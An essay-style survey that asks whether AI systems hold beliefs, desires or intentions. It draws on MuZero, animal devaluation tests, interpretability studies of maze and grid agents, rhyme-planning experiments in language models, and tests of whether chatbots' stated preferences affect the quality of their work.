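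MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2020, learned chess, Go and Atari games without being given a model of their rules. One part of it turns an observation into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second part predicts the reward for each move and the hidden state that follows. A third estimates which moves are promising (the policy) and how much reward is still to come (the value). The program plans by searching ahead through hidden states. DeepMind trained it only to predict reward, value and policy accurately, so a hidden state needn't contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

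A robot built this way attaches the reward to the *move* into A. Carrying the robot to A gives it no example of that move, so its first trip is wasted too. If training on that one trip corrects the predicted reward, a two-move search will then find B. In a maze too big to search to the end, the robot would also depend on its old estimates of future reward, which may take longer to correct.

| What the robot stores | First trip after A breaks | Charge |
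|---|---|---|
| Q-table | left, then A | 0 |
| Map and separate rewards | left, then B | 6 |
| Successor representation and separate rewards | right, then C | 4 |
| MuZero-style model | left, then A | 0 |

Only the planner's facts are independent of its goal. The successor representation has a separate list of rewards, but its predictions are partly about habits the robot acquired while pursuing the old reward. The MuZero-style model may lack facts that never affected its rewards. If C and D had always given the same charge, training would not have required the model to distinguish them.

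### The devaluation test

Psychologists do something similar with animals, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, and later let it press the lever again. In the strictest version, the lever no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If it presses less from the start, its pressing depended on how much it now values the food.

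*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that animals typically lose interest in a devalued reward, but that extensively trained animals often keep performing the action that used to produce it. When researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, actions stay sensitive to devaluation. So a single animal probably has both ways of controlling an action, and training shifts the balance between them.

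Researchers often model the sensitive kind of control as planning and the insensitive kind, habit, as Q-table learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that newer accounts question this and link habits to mere repetition. A rat that keeps pressing may have a high stored value for pressing, or it may have no stored value, like the robot that follows arrows.

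Passing the test is also ambiguous, because a robot with a planner and one with a successor representation both change course. Changing where the rooms lead can distinguish them. Suppose all the chargers work again, but the left room now leads to C and D and the right room to A and B. The owner puts each robot in each room and lets it try the doors there. Back in the hall, the robot with the planner goes right and gets 10. The one with the successor representation goes left and gets 4, because it still predicts that going left ends at A.

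### In what sense a Q-value is a besire

The value function was the grid robot's best candidate for a besire, because it is an estimate that also determines what the robot does. A Q-value, such as the entry of 10 for charger A, is a besire in the sense that it both estimates reward and guides the robot's choice, and nobody can recover the fact and the value from the number alone. A Q of 5 could stand for a charger that always gives 5 or for one that gives 10 half the time.

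The objection is that a Q-value is only a stored evaluation. A restaurant guide's star ratings combine facts about the food with the critic's tastes, but the guide has no desires. Similarly, the Q-table moves the robot only because the robot's program picks the highest number. If the program picked the lowest, the same table would lead the robot to D. On this view, the Q-value is a belief about future reward, and the desire is in the rule for choosing or in the reward that shaped the table.

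Neither the rule nor the reward is a very good candidate for the desire. The rule is the same in every robot of this design, so it can't explain why one heads for A and another for C. The reward may no longer exist after training. Still, the objection is right about the direction of fit. When the robot finds that A no longer works, the entry changes, and the robot does nothing to make A work again. By Smith's test, the entry is a belief about what A will give. It also moves the robot to go there, so it resembles Gregory's beliefs about reasons more than a state with both directions of fit towards the same thing.

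### States that depend on the goal

All these designs assume that the world is already divided into rooms and chargers. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that this division depends on the goal. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that a thirsty person groups various objects together as cups because they all serve to quench thirst, not because they have anything more basic in common.

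In their formal definition, an experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Let $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ be the set of all probability distributions over experiences. A goal $g$ is a preference ranking of these distributions, and $P \sim_g P'$ means that the agent ranks $P$ and $P'$ equally. The "telic states", from the Greek for "end", are the groups that result from putting equally ranked distributions together:

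$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/{\sim_g}$$

In one example, a person can walk to the park by six routes. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into two telic states, the routes that pass her café and the routes that don't. She learns by changing her policy so that the experiences it produces move closer, in KL divergence, to a telic state she prefers.

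Amir and colleagues conclude that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a world model arise together. Their mathematics supports something weaker. The probability of an experience is a product of two factors:

$$P_\pi(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i \mid o_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i \mid o_1,\dots,o_i)$$

The factor $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $e$ gives the probability of each observation. By assumption, the agent has a fixed model of $e$, and the goal doesn't appear in it. The walker must know which routes pass the café before she can group them by her wish for coffee. A Humean could therefore call her model of $e$ a belief and the ranking a desire, and say that telic states come from using both.

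They also suggest that an agent with telic states might adapt more easily when a reward moves but the underlying goal stays the same. The charger robot could adapt this way if its goal were "reach a working charger", but it would stop preferring the routes to A only because its model of the world had changed. Their idea describes the MuZero-style robot better, since a network trained for one goal may never store the distinctions another goal would need.

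### A network that tracks the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside a network trained with reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that were active at the cheese's location. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the network's most likely move at a decisive square in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11%. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the part of the maze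 corresponding to that activation.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the evidence fits a belief about the cheese's location at least as well. When they replaced the channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was far from the top-right corner, the network did not go to that location, much as it often does not go to real cheese in such places. So the channels affect where the network takes the cheese to be, and something else determines whether it goes there. Whether it goes there seems to depend on distance, because three measurements of distance predicted with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71% for always guessing "yes".

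### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and the whole grid as text, with letters marking its own position and the goal. It reasoned in writing and then chose up, down, left or right. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

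The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the agent had to fetch the key to a locked door before it could reach the goal, it did so and reached the goal in every run.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Removing the door is close to a devaluation test, because it makes the key worthless, and the agent mostly passes. The failures could come from a desire for keys that isn't in the prompt. But the prompt still explained how keys open doors,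 so the agent may have mistakenly believed that it needed one.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Given a square's coordinates as well, each probe classified the square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Across all kinds of square on the whole map, a nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time and a linear one about 39%. The nonlinear probe found 83–99% of goal squares but also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. Even on the largest grids, its best estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average.

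The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from the agent's imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the probe probably adds some of the imprecision, because the agent's moves were optimal more often on the real grid, about 87% of the time.

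Finding the goal's position in the model's activity shows that the model stores a fact about the grid, but not that it wants to go there. A model that had to describe the grid or avoid the square marked G would need the same fact. As with the grid robot, telling the fact apart from the goal would take runs in which the model isn't heading for G, for example because the instruction is to "avoid G" or "go to the key".

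### Editing the activity and editing the reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by altering the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity on a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place and copied it into a run on the original grid. Copying one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, whereas copying all the layers always did. But copying every layer at the part of the text that contains the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid to read. The result confirms that the model uses facts about the grid, but the copying did not change the agent's aim of reaching the goal.

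In a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure facts and values separately. They decoded a belief $q$ about the current state with probes and inferred a value $g$ for each state from the agent's choices. They then calculated how much value its move $a$ gave up:

$$R = \max_{a'} E_{s \sim q}\big[g(s_{a'})\big] - E_{s \sim q}\big[g(s_{a})\big]$$

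Here $s_a$ is the state that the move leads to. If $R$ is 0, the move is the one a Humean would expect from that belief and those values. On average $R$ fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, so reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to what the inferred values would recommend, even though its decoded beliefs about the grid became vaguer. But the inferred values are unreliable. They predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, when guessing would give 25%.

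The model's reasoning provides better evidence that its choices can vary independently of the facts it reports. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for the model's preferred move and six reports about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one report changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In three other examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

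Adding a claim to the model's written reasoning changed its move much more reliably than altering its internal activity. A sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct always switched its preferred move when the model gave the move it would eventually make a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move about 10% of the time. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a certain move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing it in a random direction. Replacing all the activity at the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 21% of cases.

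An agent that reasons in writing may therefore keep part of what directs it in the text, where an engineer can read and change it. But the added sentence is more like a decision than a desire because, like the grid robot's arrows, it specifies a move rather than an outcome.

### Whether internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this line of research is too fragile to identify beliefs and desires by itself. Its usual method is to list what a belief does, find an internal state that does those things, and conclude that the state is a belief. They object that other states could fit the same list. For example, a probe trained to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what experts widely believe.

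Their main example is acceptance, which Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for a particular purpose. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action and have to be fairly consistent, but they vary with the stakes. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the evidence and the stakes separately and observe the effects in many settings. A probe that works on grids can't show whether the model believes that the goal is in the corner or only accepts it for the task.

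They make a similar point about desire. On one theory they discuss, a desire typically affects attention, pleasure and sensitivity to reasons as well as action. They doubt that even perfect access to a network's insides would reveal a state with so many effects. Quoting a 2017 neuroscience paper, they compare the attempt to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would never lead anyone to the idea of flight. They would start by studying behaviour while varying the model's instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. In one study they cite, models that had read about or debated a topic changed both their stated opinions and their choices.

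They are right about probes, as the cheese network shows. Its channels looked like a goal until the researchers saw how the network behaved when the cheese was in unusual places. But behaviour alone isn't enough either, because systems that work differently inside can behave the same way. The planner and the Q-table robot make identical trips until A breaks, and again once the Q-table has adjusted. Similarly, the changes in models' opinions and choices after reading could reflect a change in their beliefs, their desires or both. Friedman and Duede are right that this result can be stated without mentioning beliefs, but stated that way it doesn't show whether the models store facts and goals separately.

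*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a dispute in animal research that behavioural experiments alone could not settle for decades. The dispute was about why animals that receive inescapable shocks later fail to escape avoidable ones. One theory was that they learn that nothing they do matters. The other was that passivity is the default and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Then researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were able to stop the shocks. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as only the second theory predicted. The brain intervention was decisive, but the researchers needed the theories to choose it and the rats' behaviour to interpret the result.

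Friedman and Duede could accept this, since they grant that internal methods have some value and deny only that they matter most. An experiment on the coding agent could combine behavioral and internal methods. Suppose reinforcement learning has rewarded the agent for passing software tests. Its owner mentions that one group of tests checks a feature nobody will use again, but doesn't tell it what to do. She gives the same task to an exact copy without this information. Schulz and Scheuber point out that no experiment on people can have such a control. If the agent neglects those tests and the copy doesn't, passing them mattered to the agent only as a means to something else. If both work equally hard on them, she can check whether the agent uses the fact elsewhere, such as when advising a user which code to delete, and whether the fact is still present in its internal activity while it works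 on the tests. If so, the agent has the fact and is still trying to pass the tests.

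## Whether next-token predictors contain states that the text is made to fit

If the coding agent wants its tests to pass, the obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing them. A base model is trained only on prediction and has had no such reward. It acts only by producing text, so a state with the world-to-mind direction of fit would be one that leads it to write text matching that state.

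### What prediction training rewards

Suppose the training text contains the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it / His hunger was like a ...". When the training program reaches "starving", the next word is "rabbit" whatever the model predicts. If the model gave most of its probability to "habit", the program adjusts the weights and leaves the poem unchanged. Training can reward the model for matching the text but not for changing it, because the model has no opportunity to change it.

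In use, a base model also seems to reflect its prompt rather than act as an agent. It will continue a sermon as readily as a ransom note. The 2022 essay "Simulators" compared such a model to the laws of physics, which determine how people behave but have no aims of their own. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has similarly described chatbots as playing roles, which would make a wish in the text the character's rather than the model's.

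The argument from training leaves out the network's internal activity. When the network predicts a late word, it can draw on its activity from earlier in the text. Training can therefore strengthen a state at the end of one line because it helps predict the end of the next. Poets often choose a rhyme early and write towards it, so a network that guesses the rhyme early will also better predict the words in between. Prediction training could produce a state that represents the end of a line in advance and affects the words before it. But training would keep this state only because it accurately represented what poets do.

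Next-token training may put little pressure on a model to develop such states. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that the training text supplies "an" before "accountant" even if the model predicted "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. The paper suggests that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output would have more need to plan.

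### Forecasts that make themselves true

Once people use the model, the text it predicts is no longer fixed, because its output becomes part of that text. Some of its predictions therefore help produce the text they predict.

This can happen without any aim. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins that may be biased to any degree. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives heads a probability of

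$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

With a real coin, this estimate settles on the coin's true bias. If the model generates the tosses itself, heads and tails are equally likely at first. One head raises the probability of another to 2/3, and ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12. The proportion of heads eventually settles, but every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The forecast and the text end up agreeing, although nothing in the model aimed at that proportion. At each step the forecast changed to match the text, as a belief should.

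The same thing can happen with a rhyme. Suppose half the poets who write the line about the carrot end the next line with "rabbit" and half with "habit". Those planning to end with "rabbit" use the word "like" 60% of the time, and the others 10%. A perfect predictor gives "like" a probability of 0.35. If it picks "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.5 to 0.86, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.31. Over many runs, half the lines end in each word, as the poets' lines do.

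Suppose a researcher changes the predictor's internal activity so that it treats "rabbit" as certain. The probability of "like" rises to 0.6, and the line ends in "rabbit". Changing a pure forecast can therefore change both the end of the line and the words that lead up to it, so observing both effects isn't enough to show that a predictor has a desire.

### The rhyme study and its successors

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant the company had post-trained. When they gave it the line about the carrot, it wrote the line about the starving rabbit. They had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. They studied it through a simplified copy of the network whose units, called features, mostly respond to one recognisable thing each. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had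 written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. These features had also made the word "like" more probable, through features for comparisons. Adding features for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", could make the line end in "green", but only if the researchers added them at the line break. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote about a white rabbit or a green meadow instead of the night.

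The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Because Haiku had been through post-training, the study can't show what training on prediction alone produces.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, including base versions. To steer a model towards a new rhyme, they averaged its activity over lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activity at a single token. In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed at all. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. One model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards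 rhymes with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme produced it almost as reliably as ordinary lines produced the original. The effects were generally weaker in base models than in their post-trained versions.

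All the models responded to steering on the last word of the first line. This is weak evidence of a plan, since the steering may just make the network process "brick" as if it were "pain". Steering at the line break is more informative, and it had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It also worked in their base versions, which is the best evidence here that prediction training alone can produce a state that the text is made to fit.

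Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that Gemma-3-27B was unusual. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. The swap had almost no effect on the other models, which relied on the rhyming word in the first line rather than on the activity at the line break.

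Even in Gemma, the state may represent how the first line ended rather than how the second will end, since the two endings rhyme. Haiku's "rabbit" state isn't ambiguous in this way, because the word wasn't in the first line.

Other results suggest that the same model can plan in some tasks and not in others. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. The model sometimes planned when writing code. In one task, it had to write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was already active just before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different program, which did not sort the digits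 and failed the tests.

The base version of this model solved the tasks where the post-trained version improvised, but did worse on those where the post-trained version planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refines planning that is already there. They chose only tasks that the post-trained version could solve, so the base version was bound to look worse overall, but this doesn't explain why it fell behind mainly on the tasks that involved planning.

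Hanna and Ameisen studied post-trained Qwen-3 models and found planning over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant", which made "an" more likely than "a". When the larger models wrote couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could switch them to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, those models rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had.

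This seems to conflict with the findings of Maar and colleagues. The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the altered activity in place while they checked, and either might have produced the rhyme regardless of the words before it. They also found that planning improved with model size, so much larger models may plan further ahead.

### What happens when the text goes another way

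Ward's criterion is that a directive state can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. The features for "green" seem to meet it, because after different first lines they led the model to that word through different phrases. But a forecast could meet it too, just as the grid robot's belief about the charger could. A more revealing test is to block the phrase leading to "green" and see whether the state changes or the model finds other wording that still leads to the word.

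Hanna and Ameisen did something close to this by putting the wrong article into the text. After the right article, models generally produced the planned noun more than 60% of the time. After the wrong one, even the best models did so only 30–40% of the time. In those cases the model kept to the planned noun even though the result was ungrammatical, as in "a accountant".

The results for sums were more striking. Suppose a text says that there were five dogs and two went away, and the researchers continue it with "Now there is". Small models tended to ignore the grammar and give the correct number, 3. The two largest models tended to write 1, which fits "is" but gets the sum wrong. Their answer had changed to fit the text, which makes sense for a forecast, because an author who has written "is" will probably write "1" next.

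A shopper who wants butter will take another route if an aisle is closed. Similarly, if a model had a state that the text had to fit, and that state specified the noun "accountant", the model could still reach the noun after writing "a" instead of "an" by continuing with "certified accountant". Counting such detours in base models would give better evidence of such a state than only planting a word and checking whether it appears.

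### Williams's five properties of intentions

A planned word might be more like an intention than a desire. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examines this in the paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* The result is mixed, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. He explains the argument and assesses two kinds of internal state in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*.

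One kind of state is an output feature, such as Haiku's "rabbit". Another is a function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a task. Eric Todd and colleagues gave a model pairs of opposites, such as "rich, poor", followed by a word whose opposite it had to supply. They extracted a pattern that helped the model do this. When they added the pattern while the model was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

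Williams compares both with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions.

| Property | Example in a person | Verdict on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge is supposed to get it there | Some evidence, but it depends on what "function" means |
| Distance in time | Intending to click one's fingers now, or to retire at 65 | Fairly strong, though the limits are unclear |
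| Abstraction | Intending an exact dance step, or just to get a well-paid job | Fairly strong, though the limits are unclear |
| Commitment | Settling on one option and sticking to it | Weakest |
| Planning | Choosing means to an end and ruling out conflicting plans | Fairly strong for output features |

The evidence for planning is that features for a rhyme activate features for words that would complete it, much as having a goal leads a person to think of ways to achieve it. "Function Vectors in Large Language Models" does not look for relations of this kind.

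Both kinds of state have a directive function if that means only that they help cause a certain output. But on accounts like Millikan's, a state's function depends on its history. A model generates no text during pure prediction training, so a state's ability to steer the text may be a side effect of its usefulness for prediction. Williams therefore thinks that some language models may have states with a directive function in this historical sense, while others have states that merely play a directive role. He adds that the same feature may be descriptive while the model processes a prompt and directive once it starts writing.

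This historical objection would be less serious if human intentions lacked such a function too. *Conscious Intentions* describes two views of what intentions are for. One, linked to Bratman, is that they coordinate actions over time. The other, inspired by Anscombe, is that they give people knowledge of what they are doing. The paper also reports that Velleman doubts that intentions have any function of this kind. If he is right, a planned word could be an intention without having such a function.

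Commitment is a bigger obstacle to calling these states intentions. A person can want two incompatible things, but an intention is supposed to settle which one she will pursue. Carruthers, in *The Will*, similarly describes intentions as tending to sustain themselves, exclude rival options and resist temptation. At the line break, however, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active and both influenced what followed. Williams suggests that over ten runs such a model might end seven lines with "rabbit" and the rest with other words.

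A forecaster should keep both words active, since it should give weight to every likely ending until the text rules some out. Shanahan makes a related point about twenty questions: a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one, and if the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits the same clues. Since "habit" hardly fits after "like a starving", one could reply that the model and the word-picking program together commit to an ending. But in that case the words already written exclude "habit", and no state of the model has to.

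### Desire, intention or self-fulfilling belief

A planned word resembles both a belief and an intention, so the list-matching method that Friedman and Duede criticise gives no clear answer. Some philosophers would say we need not choose between the two, because they think an intention is a kind of belief.

Millikan suggested that Nora's intention to go to the library also describes where she will be. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman goes further and treats an intention as an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. In his view, people want to understand what they are doing, so they are inclined to do what they expect of themselves. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Kieran Setiya holds that to intend to do something is partly to believe that one will do it because of this very belief.

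A planned word also represents what will happen and helps to bring it about. But Velleman's account includes a motive that makes people act as they expect to. In a base model, the program that picks the words is what makes the text fit the forecasts. If that program always picked the least likely word, the same forecasts would make themselves false. Setiya's account would require the model to represent that the line will end in "rabbit" because of that very representation. The experiments found no such representation. Hanna and Ameisen observe that planning features seem simply to represent the planned word, and aren't specific to planning.

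The idea that intentions are beliefs has well-known critics. Bratman describes a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. Donald Davidson describes a man who presses hard on a pad, trying to make ten carbon copies, and doubts that he is succeeding. If he does succeed, he has made the copies intentionally. If these critics are right, showing that a model expects to write "rabbit" isn't enough to show that it intends to.

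Another objection, which goes back to Paul Grice, is that people usually decide what to do without first having evidence that they will do it. If the decision were a belief, it would look like wishful thinking. Defenders reply that such a belief is harmless when holding it makes it true. Haiku's own "rabbit" was based on evidence of how such couplets continue, namely the rhyme and theme of the first line. The planted "green" is more like a belief that lacks evidence but makes itself true. Nothing in the poem supported it, and when it came true, it did so because the researchers had planted it.

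The clearest evidence of a desire would be a network that assigned an ending a low probability and still chose words that made that ending more likely, because a forecast couldn't explain those choices. None of these studies found this in a base model. Their findings fit a self-fulfilling belief better than a desire or an intention.

A poet who means to end her line with "rabbit" but absent-mindedly writes "habit" has made what Anscombe calls a mistake in performance, and she can cross the word out. If a base model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 and the sampling program picks "habit", neither the model nor the program has made a mistake. The model also gave "habit" some probability, and it predicts what comes next from the text with "habit" included.

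## Whether the stated preferences of trained chatbots move their behaviour

A chatbot that won't discuss suicide looks more like something with a desire than a base model that expects a line to end in "rabbit". One could say that the chatbot wants its character, the assistant, to avoid the subject, or that it firmly expects the assistant never to discuss it. If the chatbot were only a list of probabilities, it would be hard to deny that these two descriptions mean the same thing, since different mixtures of old expectations and reward can produce the same list when developers train with a KL penalty.

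But the two descriptions predict different behaviour once the model sees the assistant doing otherwise. Suppose a pure forecaster is 99% sure that the assistant is a character who answers questions about suicide 1% of the time, and gives the remaining 1% to a character who answers them 90% of the time. It starts with a probability of about 0.02 that the assistant will answer. If someone pastes in an earlier exchange in which the assistant answered, that probability rises to 0.43, and a second such exchange raises it to 0.89. A model that wanted the assistant to avoid the subject would have no reason to stop avoiding it after two lapses, just as Nora doesn't stop wanting milk when she finds the fridge empty.

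This test isn't conclusive. A firmer expectation would survive two lapses, and a model with the desire might infer from the pasted exchanges that it is talking to a doctor and that the subject is harmless. But a desire should also have effects elsewhere. A man who wants fewer people to die of malaria will say so if asked, but he may also give money, and he will probably take more trouble over a letter that could raise some. Researchers can therefore ask a chatbot what it prefers and test whether its stated preferences affect its work.

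### What chatbots choose when asked

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices could form a stable ranking. The method gives each outcome a number, its utility $u$, and assumes that the model chooses the better outcome more reliably when the gap is wider. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ is

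$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi(u_i - u_j)$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If two outcomes have the same utility, the model picks each half the time. If one is higher by 1, the model picks it 84% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 98% of the time. The researchers find the utilities that best fit most of the choices and then use them to predict the rest.

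Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven chatbots, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved among the followers of a certain religion, the people of a certain country or the animals of a certain species. On average, the utilities predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. Rankings like these often include preferences no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, so it matters whether a chatbot would act on them.

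Regularity in a chatbot's choices doesn't by itself settle whether its stated preferences move its behaviour. Critics of Savage's argument point out that a person's choices can fit a utility function without her having one, and the same is true of a chatbot's choices.

### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

Zhou and Ackerman told the chatbots that they were entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their piece won. The chatbots wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, translations from Chinese and postmortems (reports on what went wrong in a technical failure). Each chatbot did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece was better in each of the 8,400 pairs, without knowing which outcome each piece was written for.

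If the chatbots' stated preferences affected their work, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of chatbot and task showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also made three other changes to the prompt to check that the chatbots could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

| Prompt | Compared with | How often its piece won |
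|---|---|---|
| Outcome the chatbot ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The exhortation made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. It added about 66 words to the average postmortem, while a preferred prize added about two. The prize could still have a very small effect, since the confidence interval for the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%.

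Zhou and Ackerman rule out several simple explanations for why preferred prizes didn't improve the chatbots' work. Exhortation did improve the essays, so the chatbots weren't already doing their best. Wider gaps in utility between the prizes made no difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than no prize, so the prizes weren't too similar. Letting the chatbots reason before writing didn't help either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that paired choices don't reveal desires that motivate chatbots in the way equivalent preferences might motivate an animal.

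A Humean would first check whether the chatbots believed the sponsor was real. Nora may badly want 1,000 lives saved, but she won't take more trouble over an essay if she thinks the sponsor is imaginary. Zhou and Ackerman's best evidence against explaining their results by disbelief is that harmful outcomes made the work worse in the same kind of competition, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. This shows that the chatbots took account of the outcome, but not that they believed in the sponsor. Post-training discourages help with harmful projects, and mentioning a biological weapon might lower the quality of an essay whether or not the model thinks anyone will build one.

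The exhortation's effect could also come from a desire to comply, since a chatbot that wanted to do what users ask would write better after learning that the user wanted something exceptional. So the experiment is evidence against desires about countries and animals, but not against a desire to comply.

The effect of "world-class" fits the idea that a chatbot writes as it expects its character to write. But a character who cared about 1,000 lives would presumably try harder to save them, so on this view too we might have expected the prize to matter. The chatbot may play one character when it answers the questions and another when it writes the essay.

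### Choosing a task and doing it

An earlier study seems to have found the link that Zhou and Ackerman looked for. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older chatbots, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to score high, and counting from one to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the researchers told the chatbots to pick one of two tasks and do it, and the chatbots tended to pick the one they had rated higher. When a chatbot faced the same pair twice and picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other.

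However, Nahum and colleagues stopped each session as soon as the chatbot named its choice. The chatbot had instructions to carry out the task, so its choice was more than an answer to a questionnaire, but it never did any of the work. The choice is closer to a second statement of preference than to an act such as giving money.

The researchers also had the chatbots do every task, and found that the ratings correlated with the quality of the work at between 0.33 and 0.41. But these figures compare different tasks. A chatbot that gives a low rating to counting to a billion, and then does it badly, may have given that rating because it predicted it would do badly. If so, the rating is more like a belief about its own abilities than a desire. The ratings themselves provide some support for this. When the chatbots broke their motivation down into parts, a factor combining mastery and lack of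 fear correlated with overall motivation at 0.80, not far below the 0.90 for a factor combining interest, challenge and value. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

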